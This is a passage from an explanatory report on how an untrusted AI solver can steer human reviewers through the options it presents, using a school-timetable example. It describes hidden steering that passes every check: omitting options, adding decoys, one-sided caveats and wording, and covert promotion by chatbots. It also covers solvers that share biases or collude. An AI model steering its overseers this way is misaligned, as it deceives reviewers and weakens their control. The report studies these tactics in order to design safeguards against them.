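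In the traditional process, a planner guesses how much weight to give each organ, runs an optimiser and shows the result to a doctor. If the doctor wants something different, the planner adjusts the weights and tries again. With *plan navigation*, the computer calculates a range of plans along the Pareto frontier in advance. The doctor then moves sliders, typically one for each goal. Lowering the dose to one organ makes the other sliders move, so the doctor immediately sees the trade-off. The doctor can also lock a slider to stop that dose from rising again.

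The sliders respond quickly because the software can blend existing plans. The dose at a point i in the body is

dᵢ = Σⱼ Dᵢⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the strength of beam part j and Dᵢⱼ is the dose that one unit of it delivers at that point. Averaging the beam strengths of two plans therefore averages their doses. In a constructed example, plan A gives the rectum a mean dose of 20 gray and the bladder 40, while plan B gives them 35 and 20. If the doctor lowers the bladder's dose to 25, the software blends one quarter of A with three quarters of B, and the rectum's dose becomes 31.25.

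If both plans keep every point in the spinal cord at or below 45 gray, every blend does too. But a blend can break other kinds of limits even when both plans meet them. Suppose that at most 30% of a lung may receive more than 20 gray. Two plans each give 45 gray to 30% of the lung and nothing to the rest, but they irradiate different parts. Both plans pass, but an equal blend gives 22.5 gray to 60% of the lung and fails. The software therefore has to test the blend itself, and the clinic has to recalculate the dose after turning the plan into machine instructions.

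*Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy* (Craft, Hong and colleagues, 2012) compared navigation with the usual process for ten patients with brain or pancreatic cancer. Average planning time fell from 135 minutes to 12, while the doctor's time rose from 4.8 minutes to 8.6. Three weeks later, the treating doctors compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which, and preferred the navigated plan every time. These results are encouraging, but the study was small, took place at one hospital, and measured doctors' preferences, not patients' health. The two processes also used different planning systems, so the sliders may not account for all of the improvement.

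Nobody can blend timetables this way. The midpoint between an 8:40 and a 9:30 start, for example, is 9:05, which the district does not permit. A school district could still offer sliders for bus costs and disruption if each position gave a complete timetable that had passed the check. The district would need either a large stock of timetables calculated in advance or a solver as fast as San Francisco's.

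### Choosing which facts to highlight

A reviewer with little time cannot read every consequence of every option, so somebody has to choose which ones to emphasise. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that knows all the facts of a case but may show a reader only k of them. The reader estimates the rest and then decides. A *naive* reader uses the facts shown without considering why they were selected, while a *sophisticated* reader knows the selection rule and also learns from what is missing.

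In a constructed example, a display has room for three schools and always shows those whose hours change most. It lists changes of 100, 90 and 80 minutes. A sophisticated reader knows that no other school changes its hours by more than 80 minutes, but a naive reader might imagine a fourth school with a change of 95. The district can make this clear to both readers by adding the line "No other school changes its hours by more than 80 minutes."

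Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. A display designed for sophisticated readers may convey information through what it omits, and they prove that such a display can perform arbitrarily badly with naive readers. Finding the best display for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, whereas finding the best one for naive readers is feasible if the number of facts is fixed.

They also find that the facts shown should vary from case to case. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, a simple algorithm chose up to ten facts to show about each home. This cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home, and it also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. The algorithm has access to the whole case, so it can leave out a true fact that would push the reader's estimate in the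 wrong direction.

For a timetable, this suggests reporting each option's most unusual consequences, such as Lawton's 100-minute change, alongside the standard measures. The standard measures should stay because a reviewer comparing five timetables needs some of the same figures for each, whereas the model deals with one case at a time. The simulation had no human readers and assumed that the algorithm's objective matched the reader's. An untrusted solver could mislead reviewers through its choice of what to highlight, so the district should set the rule for that choice.

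The most informative fact is not always the most useful, because people may give it the wrong weight. In an example from Noti and colleagues, a doctor can order three tests, whose results should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the diagnosis. The doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. In the model, leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the expected error, while showing it adds the square of the difference between the doctor's weight and the true one.

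| Tests shown | Calculation | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.5² + 0² + 0.05² | 0.2525 |
| Second and third | 0.3² + 0² + 0.05² | 0.0925 |

Hiding the most informative test gives the best result as long as the doctor keeps misreading it. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests then gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for each later patient. Showing only the second and third tests gives an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, so by the third patient, showing all three has the lower total error.

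An official who redesigns school hours once in a career can't learn from practice what the figure means, so the district has to explain it alongside the figure. For example, if officials tend to overestimate what a crowded slot costs, the display can show the price of the extra buses next to the number of pupils.

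## How a solver can steer the choice by picking and describing the options

A person can have the final say over a decision and still have little control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control *real authority*. An official who approves a school timetable has formal authority, but if the official rarely has grounds to overrule the solver, the solver has most of the real authority.

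### Why a sensible official approves most proposals

Aghion and Tirole model a principal and an agent who are looking for a project. Neither knows at first which projects are good, and for each of them at least one would be very bad. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because a blind pick of her own could be much worse. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

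E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

where B is what she gains from her favourite project and α is the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite.

In a constructed example, an official has time to investigate one decision in five (E = 0.2), the solver finds its favourite option 90% of the time (e = 0.9), and α is 0.6. The official makes her own choice in 20% of cases and approves the solver's proposal in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. On average she gets 63% of the best possible result, compared with 20% if she rejected everything she had not investigated. Approving the proposals she has not investigated is the right policy for her, even though the solver then settles most of the decisions.

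Overload and urgency lower E, which shifts real authority to the agent. The agent may also have a reason to keep the principal uninformed. In the model, he gains from making her investigation easier only if β > e, where β is the fraction of his best result that he gets when she chooses. With e = 0.9, a solver would lose by helping the official investigate unless her preferred option gave it more than 90% of the benefit it would get from its own.

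A formal check can strengthen the solver's position. In a variant of the model, the principal approves a proposal only after the agent gives her verifiable information that rules out a harmful project. Passing the check gives her this assurance about the hard constraints, which may be enough for her to approve the proposal before she has examined the rest.

### One offer and a fallback

Even a reviewer who understands every option perfectly can have little control if the solver decides what to offer. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a *setter*, such as a school superintendent, who puts a single budget to the voters. If they reject it, a fallback budget applies. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

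In a constructed version, each timetable is scored from 0 to 100 by how much it favours low bus costs over short-term convenience for families. Every timetable passes the check, whatever its score. The reviewer prefers a score of 50 and dislikes deviations in either direction equally, while the solver's objective is highest at 90. The reviewer accepts any timetable that scores at least as close to 50 as the fallback does.

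| Fallback | Offers the reviewer accepts | Solver's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 |

For a fallback q below 50, the solver offers the smaller of 100 − q and 90. With a fallback of 20, it offers 80, which is 30 points from what the reviewer wants, as far away as the fallback itself. The right to refuse protects the reviewer from anything worse than the fallback, but the solver can take all the benefit of moving away from it.

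A better fallback therefore helps the reviewer even if nobody uses it. Romer and Rosenthal show that voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without their consent, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves the service with no money. They suggest testing their model on Oregon's school budgets. A school board there could raise a limited amount without a vote, and the limit grew by 6% a year from a base that depended on the district's spending in 1916. The model predicts that, where this limit is below what voters want, a smaller limit leads them to approve a larger budget.

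Offering several options need not change the outcome much. Suppose the fallback is 20 and the solver offers 79, 84 and 90. The reviewer compares them carefully and chooses 79, because 84 and 90 are both worse for the reviewer than the fallback. The solver has given up one point compared with its single offer of 80, and the record now shows a choice among three options.

The model assumes that the solver knows the reviewer's preferences and that there is only one round. If the solver knew only that the reviewer's ideal was between 45 and 50, it would have to offer 70 instead of 80 to be sure of acceptance. This is a problem for tools that ask reviewers what they want, because an untrusted solver can use the answers to work out how far from the reviewer's ideal its offer can be and still be accepted. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive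 structure" on political processes.

More rounds do not always help, particularly when a committee decides by majority vote. In the constructed example below, three members divide 100 after-school places among their areas, while the solver tries to send as many as possible to a fourth area.

| Proposal | Area A | Area B | Area C | Fourth area | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | |
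| 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 30 | A and B |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 55 | B and C |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 85 | A and C |

Each proposal gives two members more than they had, but all three end up with less than at the start. These members vote without looking ahead, but foresight may not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in its model, an agenda setter who can make repeated proposals gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even though the voters anticipate her later moves. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds in problems of dividing resources. A single reviewer who accepts only improvements cannot end up worse off this way, because no accepted proposal makes them worse off.

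### Selection power

*Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) defines *selection power* as an AI agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the range of candidate options, controlling which of them people see, and framing them and attaching reasons to them. In the paper's notation, Y is the set of admissible options, S is the subset the agent presents, and R(S) is the set of reasons it attaches. In the ten-school case, Y is the feasible set and S is the option set.

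A solver can influence a decision without breaking a rule. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz use the term *cosmetic alignment* for a system that meets every procedural requirement while its omissions, ordering or framing systematically move outcomes away from what its principal intended. Every option in S passes the check, so testing the options one at a time cannot reveal the steering. Their experiments with financial tasks involved no human decision-makers, so evidence about how far people follow such steering has to come from elsewhere.

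### Leaving options out

A solver can steer the choice most directly by leaving options out, because reviewers cannot choose a timetable they are not shown. In the ten-school case, 2,304 of the 7,776 lawful timetables open no preschool at 7:50. A solver could omit all of these and still build a varied set from the other 5,472. A reviewer who saw five timetables, each with at least one preschool opening at 7:50, might conclude that early preschool openings were unavoidable.

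Hiring research offers evidence that an irrelevant feature can strongly affect a shortlist. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) tested whether language models favour résumés they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. A manager who interviewed everyone on the shortlist fairly would still pass on the bias, because they would never meet the candidates it excluded.

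### Decoys

Adding an option can also steer a choice. In the *attraction effect*, which Huber and colleagues described in 1982, adding a decoy makes one of two existing options more attractive. The decoy is worse than that option in every respect, but at least as good as the other in at least one respect.

An earlier section described three timetables that fit this pattern. The compromise has a peak of 2,406 pupils and an average change of 45.5 minutes. The timetable closest to present hours has a peak of 4,393 and an average change of 17.5 minutes. A third, hypothetical timetable has a peak of 2,450 and an average change of 50 minutes. It is worse than the compromise on both measures, but it has a lower peak than the timetable closest to present hours.

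*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) models the effect using each option's rank on each attribute. With two timetables, each ranks first on one measure and second on the other. Adding the third leaves the compromise first on peak and second on change, but the timetable closest to present hours drops from second to third on peak. Someone who judges partly by rank will lean towards the compromise, although neither original timetable has changed.

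*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tests for this effect with a language model acting as a recruiter. In one task, the model hires a nurse based on two equally important skills. One candidate is stronger in clinical decision-making and the other in patient care. The experiment measures the bias by comparing how often the model picks the target candidate with and without a decoy. This is evidence about using a model to pre-select options, but much weaker evidence about how officials choose.

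A dominated timetable may have an advantage that the measures leave out, so it is not always a decoy. It looks suspicious if it has no such advantage and the solver's recommended option dominates it.

### Order

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on order, reasons and wording. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, either with a search engine or by talking to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of the chosen books would be sponsored if the promotion had no effect.

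Order alone made little difference. When the search engine placed sponsored books at the top of its results, people chose one 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. When the chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally, the figure was 26.8%. This was above chance but not significantly higher than with the search engine.

AI systems may respond to order quite differently than people do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six language models chose among three products, and listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, though the effect was not statistically significant for one model. If a district used a second model to screen the solver's timetables, that model could therefore introduce an ordering effect that the district's officials would not have shown themselves.

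### Defaults and recommendations

A default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. For example, a district might adopt the solver's first timetable unless the official objects by Friday. The fallback, by contrast, applies only after the reviewer has rejected every option. A recommendation acts as a weaker default because following it usually takes less effort than justifying a different choice.

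Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how strongly recommendations affect hiring. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system whose racial bias the researchers controlled. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates without AI assistance or with a neutral system. When the system was moderately biased towards either group, they followed its preference, and when it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time.

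These participants could see the rejected candidates and were free to choose them, so omission cannot explain the result. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and correct the traces of AI bias in their own decisions. HRD also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. Wilson's results suggest that such review may remove little of the bias.

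The experiment shows that people can reproduce a system's preference even when they show no such preference on their own. But it tested recommendations rather than options that take effect automatically, and a hiring exercise differs from a public decision with parents present.

### Selective reasons

Salvi and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books. With the same order and interface, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% in the neutral chat. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

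The chatbots praised the sponsored books and gave one-sided reasons against the others. They attached caveats and warnings to ordinary books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave ordinary books flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics had the strongest statistical links with participants choosing sponsored books, ahead of tailoring the pitch to the participant. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this analysis cannot show that the caveats caused the choices.

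Fabrication was rare, so an official who checked every statement for accuracy would probably miss much of this steering. In a timetable display, for example, the solver might mention staffing problems at a preschool under one option and leave out equally serious problems under another, which would make the comparison unfair even if every sentence were true.

### Wording

Wording can steer a choice even when the facts are the same. The compromise timetable puts 2,406 pupils in its fullest slot, which also means that 59% of pupils avoid the busiest time. The first description draws attention to crowding and the second to the pupils who avoid it. If a solver described one timetable the first way and another the second way, the two would be hard to compare.

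In the book experiment, promotional descriptions were on average 67 words longer than descriptions of other books and used more confident, less analytical language. When Salvi and colleagues told some chatbots to hide their intent, the difference in length fell to 29 words and the share of sponsored choices fell to 40.7%, still about twice the rate expected by chance. Differences in length statistically accounted for more than half of the gap between open and hidden persuasion.

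Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot promoted books openly, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share of sponsored choices only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Participants in every condition were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so a reviewer's satisfaction with a choice is poor evidence that nobody steered it.

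Choosing an e-book has low stakes, and the participants had no duty to anyone else. An official with several weeks and a staff might resist steering better. But a timetable for thousands of pupils is much harder to judge than a novel, so the solver's descriptions have more influence.

### Why a good track record is not enough

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) shows why a district can be wrong to trust a solver just because its past recommendations all matched what the officials wanted. In the paper's model, an AI system may misinterpret a menu of options, by overlooking some or considering others that are not on it, before picking the option it ranks highest. An observer sees only the recommendations, not the interpretation or the ranking behind them.

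In a constructed example, an official prefers timetable A to B and B to C. The solver's recommendations match these preferences, since it recommends A whenever A is available and B when the choice is between B and C. But suppose the solver has been overlooking C because of a fault in how it reads the options. Its recommendations would then be the same whether it ranked C first, second or last. If it ranks C first, an update that repairs the fault will make it start recommending C, the timetable the official likes least.

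Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can identify the ranking if the system interprets one menu as containing another exactly when it really does. The observer also needs to see the recommendation from every possible menu. Three options make seven menus and ten make 1,023, so a district that has seen a few option sets cannot apply this test. The proof does not show how often real systems hide such differences.

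### Intended and accidental steering

Steering is intended when somebody designed the solver to favour an outcome, as with the sponsored books, or when the solver selects or describes options to bring one about. Otherwise it is accidental. The preference for machine-written résumés that Xu found can arise without anyone wanting it, but it still changes who gets an interview.

Accidental steering can also affect later decisions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that language models screening résumés favoured candidates who expressed trust in AI over others with matched qualifications. Its simulations suggest that this can change who sits on a decision-making body, and so how much that body later delegates to AI. *BiasLab* (2026) found that all the models it tested preferred AI-assisted hiring, and warns organisations against relying on a model's assessment of whether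 to adopt one.

Some cases are harder to classify because the vendor, rather than the organisation using the model, chose the values it favours. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared versions of the same open-weight model before and after *alignment training*, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Across 20 two-option business scenarios, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation in response to legitimate changes in circumstances. In a separate ranking task, the training also shifted the priority given to different stakeholders. A district might therefore adopt a vendor's view of how to weigh families against taxpayers without knowing that the vendor had one.

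Decision records can help distinguish these cases if they include the options the solver generated but did not show, the reasons it gave, and the fallback in force. The signs below are inferences from the models and experiments above, not a validated test.

| Evidence in the records | Suggests intended steering | Suggests accidental steering |
|---|---|---|
| Offers after the fallback improves | They move towards the reviewer's ideal | They stay much the same |
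| Missing options | They differ with each reviewer's known views | They share an irrelevant feature, whoever is reviewing |
| Reasons and caveats | Warnings collect on the rivals of one favoured option | The same wording recurs across unrelated decisions |
| Recommendations after priorities change | They keep serving one party's interest, with new justifications | They return to the same general values |

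The first row comes from the take-it-or-leave-it model. If the fallback rises from 20 to 45, a strategic solver lowers its offer from 80 to 55, although the reviewer still wants 50. A solver with a fixed bias has no reason to change its offer. But a solver following a crude instruction to promote one option can also keep its offer fixed, so an unchanged offer does not rule out intent.

Comparing many records can reveal patterns that individual reviewers miss. Salvi and colleagues compared hundreds of conversations and found that the chatbots that hid their intent still wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books and attached more caveats to the rest. But a school district that makes the decision only once has just one set of options to examine, and if the descriptions in it are lopsided, that may be due to chance.

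## Limiting the solver's hold over the options

A district that makes a decision only once cannot count on its records to reveal steering, so it has to limit the solver's influence before the search begins. The reviewer can set a standard in advance and reject any option below it. The district can also take over some of the solver's work, such as generating or describing the options.

### Announcing a threshold

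*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies a person who asks an agent to look through n options and propose one. Each option has one value to the person and another to the agent. The person knows how the values to her are distributed, but she sees only the proposed option, which she accepts or rejects. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that if she announces in advance a suitable minimum value that she will accept, she gets on average at least half of what she would get by seeing all n options and choosing for herself. The guarantee holds even if the agent ranks the options in the opposite order to hers.

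In a constructed example, a solver examines two timetables. Their values to the reviewer are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a rejected proposal is worth 0. The better timetable is worth 0.667 on average. If the solver always offers the worse one and the reviewer accepts every proposal, she gets 0.333 on average.

Now suppose she announces that she will reject anything below 0.41. The solver offers the worst timetable that she will still accept.

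| Timetables worth at least 0.41 | Chance | Average value of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 34.8% | 0.607 |
| One | 48.4% | 0.705 |
| Neither | 16.8% | 0 |

Her average rises to 0.552, or 83% of what she would get by choosing herself. For a threshold θ, the average is

1/3 + θ − θ² − θ³/3,

which is highest at θ = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A higher threshold improves the offers she accepts but leaves her with nothing more often.

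The threshold protects her more when the solver has more timetables to choose from. With ten, the worst averages 0.091 and the best 0.909. A threshold of 0.77 gives her an average of 0.783 against the same hostile solver.

This works only if she keeps to the threshold. If the solver offers a timetable worth 0.35, she does better by accepting it than by getting nothing. But a solver that expects her to give in will keep offering the worse timetable, and her average falls back to 0.333. The district should therefore write down the standard before the search and say who, if anyone, may lower it.

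### Why the threshold secures half

The proof uses a *prophet inequality*, a result about a gambler who sees a series of random prizes one at a time and must take each one or give it up for good. A gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance.

The same argument applies to a solver if we treat its candidates as the prizes, ordered from its most to least preferred. The solver proposes its favourite among the candidates that meet the reviewer's threshold. This is the first acceptable candidate in that order, so it is the one the gambler would take. Because the gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, the reviewer gets the same guarantee whatever the solver prefers.

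The half comes from choosing θ so that there is a 50% chance that at least one candidate exceeds it. (Ties need a small adjustment.) Let S be the sum, over all the candidates, of the average amount by which each exceeds θ, counting zero when it falls short.

- The best candidate is worth at most θ + S on average, because its excess over θ cannot be larger than all the excesses together.
- The reviewer gets at least θ half the time, which contributes ½θ.
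- For any given candidate, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others exceeds θ. If this candidate does, the solver has to propose it and the reviewer gets its whole excess. This contributes at least ½S.

Her average is therefore at least ½(θ + S), which is at least half of the best candidate's average.

In some cases, no threshold gets the reviewer much more than half of what she would average if she could see every option. In a constructed example, timetable A is always worth 1, and timetable B is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The solver prefers A. If the reviewer could see both, she would average 1.99. If she accepts A, the solver always proposes it and she gets 1. If she accepts only B, she also averages 1.

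Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove stronger guarantees when the two sides' values are independent, meaning that options better for the solver are, on average, no better or worse for the reviewer. A single threshold guarantees about 63%. If the reviewer can also see how much the solver gains from a proposal, she can set a higher threshold for the proposals it gains most from, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. A district has little reason to assume independence with an untrusted solver, and it may have no way to measure what the solver gains.

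*Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends the approach to choosing several things together, such as a team whose members must cover certain skills between them. The person still gets a fixed share of what her own search would give, though the share depends on the constraints. Accepting some proposals only with a certain probability can help in particular cases, but it does not raise the share above half in the worst case.

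### What the guarantee takes for granted

The reviewer has to be able to tell whether a timetable meets her standard on everything the hard constraints don't cover. No program can do this for her, because a threshold that a program could test would be another hard constraint.

She also has to know how widely the solver searched. The table continues the constructed example and shows what happens when she sets her threshold for the wrong number of candidates.

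| Candidates the solver examined | Average with a threshold of 0.41 | Average with a threshold of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.783 |

If the solver examines ten timetables and reports only two, the reviewer sets the threshold too low and loses more than a third of what she could have had. If it examines two when she expects ten, she rejects everything 59% of the time. The district can run the search on its own computers and count the candidates itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on the solver's report. But even an accurate count does not show that the candidates were random draws, as the model requires. A solver that searches only where it is likely to find timetables it favours can examine thousands without finding one the reviewer would want.

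The model also assumes that the solver would rather have some proposal accepted than none. A solver that prefers the fallback can withhold every acceptable timetable, and no threshold can force it to offer one. For example, a solver that prefers the current hours might report that it found nothing good enough.

The guarantee weakens if the solver bears the search costs. Half is still achievable in a simple case where the solver only has to find out which of several known options are feasible. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) reports that beyond that case, no fixed share can be guaranteed unless the two sides can divide the costs.

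*Delegated Online Search* (2022) shows that the guaranteed share can fall to about 1/n when n candidates arrive one at a time and the solver has to propose each at once or lose it, as with job applicants who take other offers. The solver keeps passing over good candidates while it waits for one it likes much better. A district can avoid this problem because timetables do not expire.

### When the reviewer cannot see the value, or has to pay to see it

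In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study a person who can only rule options in or out beforehand, without seeing what the chosen one is worth. The agent then picks its favourite from the options that remain. The person's position is much like that of an official who approves anything that passes the check.

A constructed version of the paper's main example has ten options, each with a 10% chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth nothing. The solver always prefers the highest-numbered option it is allowed to choose. There is a 65% chance that at least one option is worth 1, but no matter which options the official rules out, the solver picks one without regard to its value, so she averages 0.10. If she could see each proposal's value and refuse the worthless ones, she would average the full 0.65. With n options, her share of the available value can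 fall to roughly 1/n, so adding more hard constraints cannot make up for a reviewer who does not judge the remaining options.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues do find a useful rule for someone in this position. If she knows how strongly the agent is biased towards each option, she can forbid every option for which the bias exceeds some limit, as a firm does when it gives its equipment buyers a budget. When the options' values are independent, the best such limit gives her at least a third of what she would get from the best possible list of permitted options. This guarantee also fails if the agent has an option of uncertain value that she cannot forbid. For a school timetable, the larger problem is that nobody may know what the solver is biased towards.

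Most reviewers fall between these extremes. They can find out what a timetable is worth, but only with some effort, such as telephoning preschools about staffing. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models a similar situation, in which the agent can lie about the value of its proposal and the person can inspect any option at a cost. Inspection costs can make it impossible to guarantee any fixed share of the best option's value, so the paper compares simple rules with the best possible rule under the same conditions.

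If consulting the solver is free, the reviewer can use whichever of two rules promises more:

1. Announce a threshold, inspect the one option that the solver proposes, and accept it if it meets the threshold.
2. Ignore the solver and take the option with the highest expected value, without inspecting anything.

The best possible rule is worth at most A + B, where A is the highest expected value of any single option and B is the average value of the best option after subtracting its inspection cost. The first rule gives at least B/2 and the second gives A, so the better of the two gives at least a third of A + B. If every option has the same inspection cost, it gives at least half.

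Inspection is most useful when the solver narrows down what to inspect. In a constructed example, one timetable in a hundred is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing, and each inspection subtracts 0.05 from the reviewer's result. A reviewer searching alone would need about fifty inspections, which would subtract 2.5, more than the timetable is worth. If the solver can predict that she will inspect its proposal, it has to propose the good timetable to get anything accepted, and she ends up with 0.95. The district should therefore give the reviewer enough time to examine one proposal properly, even if she cannot examine many.

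### Rival solvers

With a single solver, the reviewer needs to know something about the distribution of values to set a threshold, but competition between solvers can remove that need. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023), several agents each propose one option, and the person picks the one she likes best. An agent gains only if she picks its proposal.

If the solvers can see one another's candidates, the reviewer gets an option at least as good as the second-best solver's best candidate. Suppose solver A's candidates are worth 0.9 and 0.6 to the reviewer, and solver B's are worth 0.7 and 0.2. A would rather propose the one worth 0.6, but B could beat it with the one worth 0.7, so A has to propose the one worth 0.9.

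If values are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, two solvers with two candidates each guarantee the reviewer an average of at least 0.533, and five such solvers guarantee at least 0.808. A single hostile solver holding the same ten candidates could give a reviewer without a threshold an average as low as 0.091. However, using several solvers means that somebody has to run them and the reviewer has to compare their proposals. The guarantee weakens if she examines only some of the proposals.

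Competition adds little if one solver is much stronger than the others, because that solver only has to beat the best candidate the others offer. Competition can also fail when the solvers cannot see one another's candidates and their interests are strongly opposed to the reviewer's. Each solver may then propose its favourite option, which is the worst one for her, because a small chance of winning with it is worth more to the solver than a better chance with something she would like.

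Later work is more encouraging about hidden candidates. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reports that Bechtel and Dughmi showed in 2025 that the person's share of the best option approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, provided that the agents have similar sets of options. Their method uses knowledge of the distributions, so it loses one of the main advantages of competition, which is not needing that knowledge.

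Another problem is that a district's solvers may not be rivals. If two solvers both favour early preschool openings, neither loses much when the other wins. Two copies of the same language model may share a bias without communicating, and separate models could also collude. The district should use different kinds of solvers, such as a language model and a conventional optimisation program, and keep them from exchanging messages. This gives up the visibility that the strongest guarantee relies on, but that guarantee offers little protection if the solvers cooperate.

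### Drawing timetables at random

A random draw from the feasible set doesn't depend on any solver's preferences, so the reviewer can see options that every solver would leave out. For the ten schools, a program can pick one of the three times for each school at random and discard any timetable that breaks the state's rules. About 13% of the draws meet the rules, and each lawful timetable is equally likely to be drawn.

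About 30% of the lawful timetables open no preschool at 7:50. If a solver leaves them all out, five random draws have an 83% chance of including at least one, and ten have a 97% chance. Rare options take many more draws to find. A reviewer would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the best 5%, and most of the other timetables drawn would waste their time.

The reviewer can also use the draws as a standard for the solver. She first looks at five random timetables and keeps the one she likes best, which on average will be in the top sixth of all lawful timetables by her own judgment. If she then accepts the solver's proposal only when she prefers it to this one, the solver cannot leave her worse off than the random draws did. She doesn't need to estimate how values are distributed or how widely the solver searched, but she needs time to judge six timetables carefully.

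The district has to make the draws itself, since a solver could pass off selected timetables as random ones. It should also prevent anyone from repeating the draw until the result suits them. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz use a *commit–reveal* procedure to stop the solver from predicting the draw and adapting its scores. A source outside the solver generates a random number and logs a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the number without disclosing it. The source reveals the number, which decides the draw, only after the solver has finished scoring. A district could use the same procedure to prevent repeated draws, because a second draw would need a number that does not match the commitment.

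Simple random drawing becomes impractical when few settings satisfy the constraints. If only one in a billion passes the check, a program has to discard about a billion for each one it keeps. Faster methods exist for many problems, but some favour certain parts of the feasible set, and the scope statement should mention this.

### Rules for variety and separate descriptions

People can also set rules for what an option set has to contain. A district might require at least one timetable with no preschool opening at 7:50, and allow at most two that open Lawton at that time. A program can check these rules, so the solver cannot leave out a type of timetable that the district has required. The district still has to think of the types in advance.

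A solver can obey such a rule and still defeat its purpose by offering a poor example. If the only timetable it offers without an early preschool opening also puts 5,000 pupils in one slot, the reviewer may conclude that protecting preschools always causes that much crowding. The district can guard against this by asking for the timetable with the lowest peak within each type and having a second solver look for a lower one. For the ten schools, a computer can check all 2,304 timetables without an early preschool opening.

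To guard against selective reasons and lopsided wording, the district can keep the solver from describing the timetables it proposes. A fixed program can fill in the figures, and a different language model can write the prose without knowing which solver proposed which timetable. That model should describe every option under the same headings and at roughly the same length. This removes the solver's most direct means of persuasion, but the second model may have its own preferences, particularly if it comes from the same vendor. The district can test for this by giving the model the same timetable under different labels and comparing the descriptions.

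### A better fallback and a right to ask

With a better fallback, the reviewer gives up less when she refuses a poor proposal, so she can keep to her acceptance threshold more easily. In the constructed example with two timetables, if a rejected proposal leaves her with 0.3 instead of 0, her best threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.52 and her average from 0.552 to 0.617, although she uses the fallback only 27% of the time.

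The ten schools' present hours cannot be the fallback because they fail the check. The district could instead prepare a lawful timetable close to those hours and discuss it with principals before the search. This work may turn out to be unnecessary. The safeguard also fails if the solver supplies the fallback, since it can make its own proposal look good by offering a bad alternative.

The reviewer should also have the right to request a missing option. She might ask for a timetable in which no preschool opens before 8:40, or submit one that a parent has drawn up. Any timetable that passes the check joins the option set. A different solver should handle the request, because the first may have left the option out on purpose.

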